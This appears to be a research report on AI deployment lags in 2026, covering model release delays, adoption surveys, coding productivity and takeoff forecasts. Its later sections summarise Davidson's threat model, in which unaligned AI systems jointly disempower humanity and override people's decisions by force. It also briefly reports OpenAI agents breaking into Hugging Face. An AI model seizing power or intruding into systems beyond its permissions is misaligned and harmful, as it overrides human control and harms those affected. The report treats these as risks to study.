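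Several steps that delayed models in 2026 are new. OpenAI had never prepared safeguards for a model at the Critical level. Anthropic asks outside evaluators to confirm before every cyber evaluation that the test environment is properly isolated, and to check that the tasks are solvable. On their own, these steps should slow releases.

But no 2026 model has a known lag longer than GPT-4's seven months. The lags aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4's starts at the end of training, while Astra's 27 days start when OpenAI first warned the public about the model. OpenAI also had far less practice at releasing models in 2022, so the same work may now take much less time.

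The time between releases can be shorter than the time each model takes to develop, because a developer can work on several models at once. A developer that needs eight months to train, test and release each model can still release one every two months if it starts a new one every two months. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, but it could have started work on the second model before releasing the first.

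Delays have become more visible. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their pauses in 2026, and new laws require reports on models and incidents. Publicity can also make a delay appear in the record where there would otherwise be none. Suppose a developer releases two models, each three months after training. It announces one 27 days before release because of a safety concern, and the other on the day of release. The public record would show a lag of 27 days for the first and zero for the second.

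Average release times understate the wait when they leave out unreleased models. In August, Anthropic disclosed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If eight of ten models came out after two months and the other two were still internal after ten months, the average wait would be two months for the released models but 3.6 months so far for all ten. A developer may keep a model internal for reasons unrelated to safety, such as cost, so not every unreleased model is a delayed product.

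A quick release can also mean that the developer missed a problem. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the company's incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during that time. If it had noticed the incident in April, it might have released the two models later, and the longer lag would probably have reflected a more careful release.

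Even known pauses are reported late and incompletely. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not announce it for 22 days. Companies have a reason to publicise delays that make them look responsible and to keep quiet about those caused by ordinary engineering mistakes. Safety problems may therefore account for a larger share of reported delays than of all delays.

Public dates aren't enough to tell whether the total lag is growing. The most useful missing date is when a developer's staff began relying on a model for their own work, because it would show how far internal systems are ahead of public ones. If OpenAI's lag were six months and it released a better model every 75 days, its staff would be using systems two or three releases ahead of its customers'. If the lag were three weeks, the public models would be close to OpenAI's best.

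## Surveys and field data on adoption

Once a model is on sale, its economic effect depends on how many people and firms use it and how much of their work they give it. Published estimates of the US adoption rate at the end of 2025 were 18%, 41%, 54% and 78%, depending on whom researchers asked and what they counted.

### Why published rates differ

Those four figures come from three surveys that Allen (2026) compares in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The Real-Time Population Survey asks adults whether they use generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for their jobs. The Survey of Business Uncertainty asks senior executives about their firms and gives more weight to firms with more employees.

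| Survey | What it counts | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Employees whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Employees whose firm uses any kind of AI | 78% |

Weighting matters because most American firms are small, while most employees work for large ones. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but provide only 27% of jobs. Consider a hypothetical economy of 95 firms with ten employees each and five firms with 1,000 each. If 15 of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, 19% of firms have adopted it, but 70% of employees work at a firm that has. If half the employees at those firms use it, 35% of all employees do.

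Allen thinks differences like these account for most of the variation between the surveys, but they may explain less of the gap between 18% and 78% than he suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applies employment weights to the bureau's survey, and the rate rises only from 18% to 32%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. Allen notes that Census respondents may report only substantial use, and that about one in ten say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives may know more, but they may also feel pressure to say their firm is keeping up.

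Even within one survey, adoption figures vary widely depending on how use is defined. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs at all, 35% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it every day that week. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that 88% of small businesses had tried AI, 74% used it at least occasionally, and 44% used it frequently.

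Some surveys also reach firms that are unusually keen on AI. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small businesses, and 86% used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put AI use among small businesses at 66%, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). In the Census survey, which uses a nationally representative sample, about 23% of firms with one to four employees used AI in autumn 2026.

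### The Census series

The Census Bureau has asked about AI every two weeks since September 2023, when 3.7% of firms said they used it in "producing goods or services". The share reached about 10% by late 2025. That November, the bureau began asking about AI in "any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and accounting. Reported use jumped immediately. In manufacturing, it rose from about 5% to 12%. Most of the jump came from the change in wording, so a chart that joined the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

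Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the Census results, shows use on the broader question rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Its figures for December to May match the range of 17% to 20% in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Adoption sped up, rising by 2.2 percentage points in the first 24 weeks and by 5.1 points in the next 22. At the second pace, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2028, though many might use it very little.

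Large firms are well ahead in AI use. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys at a time and found that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. A year earlier, a widely shared chart of the same survey appeared to show large firms giving up on AI, with use falling from about 14% to 12% in two months. The survey question has since changed, so nobody can join the two series to see exactly what happened next, but the steady rise in 2026 is a good reason not to give much weight to a dip of that size.

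The bureau changed its survey wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order on terminology. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and notes that the government formerly called this AI. The share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey after the change, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share saying yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, and the share saying no fell by 3.9 points. If the new wording confused people, it seems to have confused mainly those who would otherwise have said no. In the following survey, 25.0% said yes.

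Firms have become better at predicting their own adoption of AI. TechInformed describes a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares what firms expected with what they reported six months later. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The surveys therefore provide a reasonable forecast of adoption six months ahead, but little information about later years.

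Adoption looks similar in other rich countries. In OECD countries, 20.3% of all firms and 52.1% of large firms used AI in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). The OECD expects those shares to reach about 45% and more than 80% by the end of the decade unless governments do more to help smaller firms.

### How much workers use AI

*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, where the three economists have asked workers about AI since August 2024.

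Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which presents the same survey, gives two figures for use at work in August 2026, 40.5% and about 44%. The lower figure probably counts only recent use, since Poleg, a writer who follows the series, reports that nearly four in ten workers had used generative AI for work in the past week. So the lower figure isn't evidence that workers are abandoning AI. The share of adults using generative AI for any purpose fell from 62% in May to 60.8% in August, but with a few thousand respondents in each survey, a change that small could easily be chance.

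The tracker also measures how long people use AI. In August, workers spent 5.3% of all work hours using it and reported saving 2.1% of work hours. In a 40-hour week, that is an average of about two hours of use and 50 minutes saved, counting workers who don't use AI. Each hour of AI use saved about 24 minutes. These are workers' own estimates, and people may find it hard to judge how long a task would have taken without AI.

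The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 people about the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database. People marked the tasks they performed, and AI users then marked the ones AI regularly helped with. The paper calls AI use "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks have a usage rate of 50% or more, and none has a rate above 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

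AI's capabilities explain only part of this pattern. A common way to predict adoption is to score each occupation by how much of its work AI could do. Based on such a score, the predicted adoption rate for medical secretaries and administrative assistants is 61%, but only 16.8% use AI. They handle sensitive records, so privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes may be holding them back. By contrast, 70.9% of special education teachers and 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted rates.

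People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do. They may have learned new uses over time, or enthusiasts may have both started earlier and used it more. If learning explains the difference, people will keep expanding their use of AI for years, even if the models stop improving.

AI companies' chat logs also provide data on what people do with AI. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in a working paper also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, warn that classifiers tend to sort chats into generic activities that many occupations share, so the logs are a poor guide to which jobs are changing.

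Worker surveys also miss work that AI does without a worker. If a retailer's AI agent settles half of all refunds unattended and the remaining staff handle the rest by hand, all of those staff could truthfully say that they don't use AI. Only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks use AI at work, but that figure doesn't include calls that a voice agent answered instead of them.

### Use of ChatGPT

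Consumers took up AI faster than firms did. Epoch AI reports that ChatGPT grew from 110 million users in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025. Paying subscribers grew more slowly, from 6 million to 20 million, so their share of users fell from about 5.5% to 4%. Most users therefore had free models that were well behind the best ones. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week.

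The number of users also doesn't measure changes in how much each person uses AI. Altman said in October 2024 that OpenAI was processing 50 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) as it had 11 months earlier. The number of users had only about tripled, so Epoch AI estimates that tokens per user may have risen by up to 20 times. Some of that increase may have come from longer answers rather than people giving AI more work.

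### Whether most AI projects fail

The best-known claim about failed AI projects, that 95% of them produce nothing, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA at MIT. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. About 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one to use. The researchers counted a tool as successful only if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit.

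The 5% is a share of all organisations, including those that never tried such a tool. Among those that ran a pilot, about a quarter succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organisations in the same report using them successfully. The sample is also small. If the percentages come from the 52 organisations in the interviews, 5% is two or three of them, and the true share could be from about 1% to 16%. But the report's summary encouraged the pessimistic reading by saying that 95% of organisations were getting no return on their investment.

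Other estimates differ by even more. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, lists figures for how many organisations have AI agents or similar systems in production:

- LangChain, which sells software for building agents, found 57.3% among 1,340 respondents.
- Forrester, a market research firm, found 24%.
- Deloitte, a consultancy that sells AI services, found 11%.
- Project NANDA found 5%.
- Capgemini, another consultancy that sells AI services, found 2% when it counted only use at scale.

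Solozobov attributes the range to different definitions of production. The sample must matter too, since people who respond to a survey by an agent-software company are likely to be building agents already. None of these figures is a failure rate, because a firm with no agent in production may have abandoned a project, may still be testing one, or may never have started.

Counting pilots instead of firms doesn't fully solve the problem, because many pilots are still running when a survey takes place. Suppose every pilot lasts a year and half of them succeed. If firms started 100 pilots last year and 300 this year, a survey would find 50 systems in production out of 400 projects, or 12.5%. Of the other 350, 50 would have failed and 300 would still be running. The measured success rate therefore falls when firms start new projects faster, even if pilots are just as likely to succeed.

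ITPro's *Half of agentic AI projects are still stuck at the pilot stage* reports on a Dynatrace survey of 919 senior leaders. About half of their agent projects were at the proof-of-concept stage. The most common obstacles were concerns about security, privacy or compliance (52%) and the technical difficulty of managing agents at scale (51%). Dynatrace sells monitoring software and could gain customers among companies with these problems. However, the survey also found that people verified about seven in ten of the agents' decisions, which is consistent with what Pan and colleagues found when they studied agents in production.

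*58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), by the software vendor Fullstory, summarises survey results from McKinsey, a consultancy that also advises firms on AI. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function, and about two in ten were scaling agents across the organisation. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents reported that AI had raised profit before interest and tax.

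*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a more careful survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found even less effect. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

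This is weak evidence that AI doesn't work. A firm can't expect much from a tool people use for an hour or two a week, and the productivity J-curve predicts that early gains will be hard to see even where firms make serious changes. Still, if AI projects were already transforming many of these firms, their executives would probably have noticed.

### Letting agents act without review

Firms may also be growing more cautious about AI after trying it. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, asked organisations that deploy autonomous agents whether they let the agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. The share answering yes fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

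The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with such agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine points. If the July survey was about as large, chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 19 points. The bigger problem is that VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, all readers or panel members who chose to take part. More of the August respondents had the final say over buying AI, but the share fell among these decision-makers too, from 88% to 61%.

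The question also combines what firms do with what they plan. In August, 32% of organisations with autonomous agents already allowed unreviewed changes in some low-risk cases, and 24% were working towards it. Plans are easy to revise after a month of bad news. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, but Plumb points out that the survey doesn't establish a cause. The result is only weak evidence that confidence can fall quickly.

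Respondents also had reason for caution from experience. Among those whose organisations test AI before deploying it, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

Researchers can best see what happens after people adopt AI in software development, because programming tools record each change. A study by He et al. found 2.09 times as many code submissions per active developer at one firm. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's account of their study, downloads did not rise correspondingly.

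The obvious explanation is a bottleneck. Besides writing a change to a program, people have to decide that it is worth making, review it, test it with everything else and release it. If AI speeds up only the writing, changes wait at the next step instead. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) would raise releases by 30%. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would rise by only 56% unless the other steps also got faster.

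METR's reviewers rejected many AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, so maintainers still have to review such changes, and faster coding gives them more to read. In Fullstory's own survey, 80% of people who work on websites and apps said they spend more time reviewing because of AI. The Bun project made a stable release 98 days after merging its AI-written code.

But the numbers fit other explanations too:

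- Programmers may split the same work into smaller submissions when an AI agent prepares them, which would raise activity without producing more software.
- Each release may contain more improvements than before. In that case, a 30% increase in releases understates the gain.
- Some of the new code may be for experiments or internal tools that nobody ever meant to release.
- The extra releases may simply be late, if programmers adopted AI recently and their projects take months to finish.
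- The 180% is the largest increase in coding activity, so it may not describe the same programmers or tools as the 30%.

Measuring how long finished changes wait for review would help choose between these explanations. If review is the bottleneck, the wait should get longer after a team adopts AI. If programmers are only splitting their work into smaller changes, reviewers should get more submissions but not more lines of code.

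The figure from He et al. needs similar care because it is a rate per active developer. If 100 active developers each made ten submissions a month, and 80 active developers later made 20.9 each, the rate per developer would rise by 109%, but the firm's total would rise by only 67%. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the additional submissions were useful.

The lack of extra downloads suggests a limit outside the software team, since more releases don't give users more time to try them. Similarly, a retailer won't receive twice as many refund requests just because its programmers improve its refund agent twice as often. The benefit has to come from handling the existing requests better or more cheaply, which neither submissions nor downloads would show.

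### Whether supply or demand limits use

AI developers' sales suggest that demand is strong. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. Axios reported in September 2026 that it was near $70 billion, but cited unnamed sources, so that figure is uncertain. Buyers wouldn't increase their spending this quickly if they found AI useless, although some of the money pays for experiments that firms may later cancel.

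At times, developers haven't been able to keep up with demand. According to the French technology site Clubic, Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, while the company had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year. At those rates, usage would have tripled in three months instead of rising by 78%, leaving demand about 70% above the plan by the end of the quarter. A developer in that position has to limit what customers can use, raise prices or find more computing power.

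A shortage like this slows the heaviest users, such as programmers who run many agents at once, but it probably isn't what stops a medical secretary or a small shop from using AI. A person who uses AI for an hour a week needs very little computing power, and a retailer that can't get enough from one developer can often buy from another. The obstacles in Dynatrace's survey were mainly security, compliance and managing agents.

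The speed at which customers switch to new models also suggests that integration is the harder step. Epoch AI looked at traffic through OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many developers' models, and found that nearly all use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months of its release. Pan and colleagues found that some firms keep old models running because a replacement would break their agents, and OpenRouter's customers may find switching unusually easy. Still, once software has a working connection to AI, a new model can reach its users in weeks.

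Falling prices will help show what limits adoption by ordinary firms. If the limit is cost and scarce computing power, cheaper models such as GPT-6.2 Sol should bring in many new firms. If it is integration, existing customers will use much more AI, but the number of firms using it will rise at about the same pace as before.

### Breadth and depth

Adoption is getting broader much faster than it is getting deeper, at least among workers. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, report that AI saved 1.6% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2025 and 2.2% a year later. Over the same year, the share of workers using AI rose from 32.7% to 43.4%. Dividing one by the other gives the average saving per user:

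| | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 32.7% | 43.4% |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.62% | 2.16% |
| Share of each user's hours saved, on average | 4.9% | 5.0% |

The time saved per user hardly changed, at about two hours in a 40-hour week, even though the models improved greatly that year. Nearly all of the increase came from new users. Allen's figures on daily use also hardly changed. About 29% of workers who used generative AI for their jobs used it every day in November 2025, almost exactly the same proportion as a year earlier.

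An average can hide deeper use among experienced workers, because new users tend to do less with AI. If existing users had gone from saving 4.9% of their hours to 5.5%, and new users saved 3.4%, the average would have risen only to 5.0%. The surveys also rely on people's guesses about their own time, which may not be precise enough to detect a modest change.

OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold while the share of American workers using AI rose by about a third. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's customers include consumers and firms around the world, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some customers are using far more AI than before. Allen thinks a few areas such as software engineering might account for enough use to justify developers' investments. Agents that run unattended for hours would also add to revenue but barely change the time workers report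 using AI.

None of these national surveys measures what share of a task AI completes, so a retailer whose AI agent settles 2% of refunds and one whose agent settles 90% both count as adopters.

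## What deployment lag does to forecasts of transformative impact

AI's effect on economic growth depends on how much work it does, which the national surveys don't measure. Many forecasts of advanced AI predict only when AI will be able to do the work, so anyone who wants to know when growth will rise has to estimate the deployment lag separately.

### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff from impact takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve around human level, and impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows. He measures capabilities by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, giving more weight to more valuable tasks. Cognitive tasks are the parts of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain.

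Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. If AI is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intend, he expected it to take about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of economic tasks to doing more than 95%.

The three-year estimate is the middle of a wide range. Davidson thought there was a 25% chance that capabilities takeoff would last less than a year and a 20% chance that it would last more than ten. The estimate already includes some deployment lag, because he counts a task as one AI can do if firms could adapt to AI doing it within a year.

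The two estimates have different starting points, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the lag. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033, but doesn't actually do 20% until 2032. By Davidson's estimates, it would be doing more than 95% from about 2042. The lag would be two years for the first 20% of tasks and more than nine years for the last 5%.

Davidson had three reasons to expect a slower impact takeoff. Computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect growth, workers facing replacement will resist, and people will hesitate to let AI make nearly all decisions. The last reason could apply even to AI that is better than people at every task, because if a person still has to approve each decision, the speed of approval limits how fast the economy can move.

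He held this view only weakly, because impact takeoff could be very fast if developers held back their best AI and then released it all at once, or if superhuman AI persuaded regulators to let it spread.

If AI is not aligned, Davidson expects impact takeoff to be faster than capabilities takeoff. People's deployment decisions would limit AI's effects until AI systems realised that together they could disempower humanity, and tried to, overriding those decisions by force. A long deployment lag would give little protection, because the dangerous systems could be running at a developer while most firms barely used AI.

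Davidson estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy. That is equivalent to automating about 6% of cognitive tasks, since the world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and half of that pays for labour. His estimate wasn't higher because he expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it became that dangerous, and people would be trying hard to profit from it in the meantime. He called the 15% estimate especially uncertain.

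### What Davidson's model leaves out

The three-year estimate comes partly from a computer model that Davidson describes in a report for Open Philanthropy. In the model, developers train AI with more and more computing power, which lets it automate more tasks. Automation then speeds up research on chips and software, and the extra economic output pays for still more computing power.

Davidson's model has no lag between developing AI and deploying it, so the economy grows extremely fast before AI can do everything. In the median result, world output doubles every 8.4 years when full capability is five years away, every 2.4 years when it is two years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. Davidson warns that these growth rates are probably too high because the model ignores lags.

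A lag would also delay advances in AI's capabilities. If firms and researchers were slow to use early AI, it would contribute less to research and investment, and full capability would come later. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about five years with AI's help and about 12 years without it, so a lag could add roughly seven years at most. He lengthened his estimates by about 30% to allow for real-world delays, including the time it takes to collect training data and move people to new tasks.

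Weak AI takes longer to deploy than strong AI, so its economic effects might arrive only shortly before those of the stronger AI that follows. This is close to the "sonic boom" argument.

Critics have questioned how much can be learned about the real world from Davidson's model. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff brings full automation sooner, because useful early AI has longer to speed up research. In his model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by three years. But takeoff might be slow because AI is hard to integrate, in which case early AI would be little help to researchers and full automation could come later.

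A critic who examined the model's code also found that if a user makes the hardest tasks harder to automate but leaves the requirements for the first 20% of tasks unchanged, the code makes the easiest tasks easier. In one case, this brought the automation of 6% of tasks forward by about 2.5 years, and in the model, reaching that threshold sets off a surge of investment. These criticisms are good reasons to doubt the model's exact dates, but they don't undermine the distinction between capability and impact.

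### Adjustment costs in GATE

Epoch AI has built a more detailed economic model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025). In it, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, computing hardware, AI research and other capital such as buildings. More computing power lets AI do more tasks and provides more "digital workers" to do them. Their output then pays for more hardware.

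GATE includes adjustment costs, which are the extra costs of expanding quickly. Building a chip factory and starting production takes about two years, for example, and the specialised equipment is hard to get in a hurry. In the model, the yearly cost of adding computing hardware is:

cost = *V* × ((1 + *a* × *x*)^*χ* − 1) / (*χ* × *a*)

Here *V* is the value of the existing hardware, *x* is the amount added per year as a fraction of the existing stock, and *a* and *χ* determine how quickly costs rise. If *a* is 1 and *χ* is 3, adding 10% a year costs about 1.1 times the hardware's normal price, adding 100% costs 2.3 times, and adding 300% costs seven times. The model has a similar but gentler penalty for expanding other capital quickly.

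The GATE model includes costs that slow the construction of data centres and factories, but none that slow a retailer connecting AI to its payment system or retraining its staff. Once the world has enough computing power to train AI for a task and run it, the AI can start work immediately. GATE also leaves out rules that reserve work for people, competition between AI companies, and shortages of training data. Displaced workers either move to other tasks instantly or never work again, depending on which setting the user chooses.

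Epoch AI's announcement of its *GATE* model (2025) reports that growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, with the gains arriving over roughly a decade. That decade is mainly the time needed to build computing power and improve AI. Davidson's estimate is also ten years, but it covers the time needed to put AI to use. Adding delays from integration and regulation to GATE would make its decade longer.

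In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts that depend on the chosen assumptions, not as its own predictions, and it doesn't recommend treating them as precise. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, which Epoch AI considers unrealistic. The model also leaves out progress in other technologies, which would speed up growth. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praises the model but calls some of its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. He also objects that the model keeps constant how much human and AI work depend on each other, when this will probably change as AI improves.

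A calculation with GATE's formula for combining tasks shows how much the missing lag could matter. In the model, tasks depend on one another, so those that AI doesn't do hold back the rest. Suppose AI does a fraction *f* of tasks in unlimited amounts and everyone else moves to the remaining tasks. With one plausible setting for how hard it is to substitute one task for another, the economy's total labour input grows by a factor of:

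1 / (1 − *f*)²

Labour input is about 1.6 times as large as without AI if AI does 20% of tasks, and 400 times as large if it does 95%. Output would grow by less in both cases because production also needs machines, buildings and land. If AI can do 95% of tasks but firms use it for only 20%, a model that doesn't include deployment lag will greatly overestimate output.

### How the speed of adoption changes the date

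Suppose AI becomes able to do a set of office tasks in 2028 but isn't reliable enough for wide use until 2030. Two years is about how long the half-life model gives for going from 50% to 99% success, if time horizons double every four months. By 2030, AI does 10% of the work, mostly under supervision. Adoption then follows a symmetric S-curve:

share of work = 1 / (1 + 9^(−2 × (*t* − *m*) / *W*))

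Here *t* is the year, *W* is the number of years adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%, and *m* is the year when AI does half the work. Because the curve is symmetric, *m* is 2030 plus half of *W*. The last column of the table shows the results if AI becomes capable two years later and every other date also shifts two years later.

| Time from 10% to 90% | AI does half the work if capable in 2028 | AI does half the work if capable in 2030 |
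|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2032 | 2034 |
| 10 years | 2035 | 2037 |
| 20 years | 2040 | 2042 |

Moving the capability date by two years moves the halfway date by the same amount, but lengthening the rise in adoption from four years to 20 delays the halfway date by eight years.

Slow adoption also spreads out the economic gains, so growth may never be fast enough to count as transformative. Suppose automating all of these tasks would make the economy 50% larger. If adoption takes four years to rise from 10% to 90%, AI adds about 11 percentage points to annual growth at the peak. If adoption takes 20 years, the peak is about 2.2 points. The economy ends up the same size either way, but if transformative impact is defined as growth above 10% a year, only the first case qualifies.

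A rise that takes 20 years is not especially slow. Going from 10% to 90% would take about 30 years at the pace electric motors spread through American factories in the 1920s, and about 15 years at the pace American workers have taken up generative AI since 2024. But the worker figures count anyone who uses AI at all, and the amount of work AI does may be growing faster or slower than the number of users.

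Good data on how much work AI does could distinguish between the two paths long before national growth figures could. In the first year after reaching 10%, adoption would rise to 25% on the four-year path but only to 12% on the 20-year path. A survey of how many refunds AI settles, for example, could detect that difference.

Adoption also might not follow one smooth curve. Suppose it starts on the 20-year path, and AI that needs little integration arrives in 2033, when AI does about 18% of the work. If adoption then continued at the pace of the four-year path, AI would do half the work by mid-2034 instead of 2040. A forecast that extends today's adoption trend could be years too late, even if adoption had followed that trend until 2033.

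### AI research as an exception

AI may spread much faster in AI research than in the rest of the economy. Davidson gives several reasons: researchers know the tasks well, much of the work is programming, and developers don't have to persuade outside customers or satisfy as many regulations. He expects impact takeoff within AI research to keep up fairly closely with capabilities takeoff.

Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May.

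If AI's share rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, it grew far faster than AI use has grown in any national survey. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and it has a commercial interest in the result. Better models also account for some of the rise, so the rise doesn't measure the speed of adoption alone.

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that someone had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

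Outside evidence is less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and newer models may do better. Still, this fits METR's finding that none of the tests AI models designed were useful. AI appears to be better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing or judging whether a result is sound.

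Automating even a large share of AI research may speed it up only moderately. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's 26% isn't directly comparable, because Claude can lead a project that still needs a lot of human work.

### Capable AI before wide economic effects

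If developers put each new model to work on research within weeks while other firms take years to adopt it, very capable AI could arrive before AI has much effect on the economy. Suppose research by AI leads to a system in 2033 that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. By then, AI would be doing about 18% of the office work in the example on the 20-year path and 75% on the four-year path. Someone watching economic growth for a warning would get much less notice on the 20-year path.

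Because of deployment lags, Davidson considers it plausible that AI will be able to kill everyone before it adds $10 trillion a year to the world economy. His 15% estimate was for the lower figure of $3 trillion.

This possibility depends on AI research leading to broad abilities. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people across many fields. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about learning from real use is one reason to agree. If AI can learn some skills only by doing jobs in the outside world, slow deployment will also slow its progress in those skills.

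Computing power could be another limit. Software research can speed up inside one company, but building more chips requires factories, equipment suppliers and electricity. Davidson doesn't expect long deployment lags in chip production, since AI used there doesn't deal with customers. But a new factory takes time to build, even with AI's help.

The pauses of 2026 also weaken the assumption that developers can use their own AI without delay. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls, according to Reuters. In September, it said it would also pause its most capable models' "inference with tool-use", according to the Press Trust of India. Inference means running a trained model, so this pause affected the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, and agents need tools to run experiments.

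But short pauses probably wouldn't change the order of events. Suppose pauses stop AI research for four weeks out of every 26, so work that would have run from 2030 to 2033 takes until mid-2033 or a little later. On the 20-year path, AI would then be doing about 19% of the office work instead of 18% when the very capable system arrived. Pauses would have to last much longer, or become more frequent as models improved, for the rest of the economy to catch up. A pause at one developer also doesn't stop its rivals.

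### What current forecasts measure

In an early 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Redwood Research's chief scientist Ryan Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that AI could largely automate AI research within four years, and a 50% chance within eight. His estimates were for the capability existing, "not necessarily being used".

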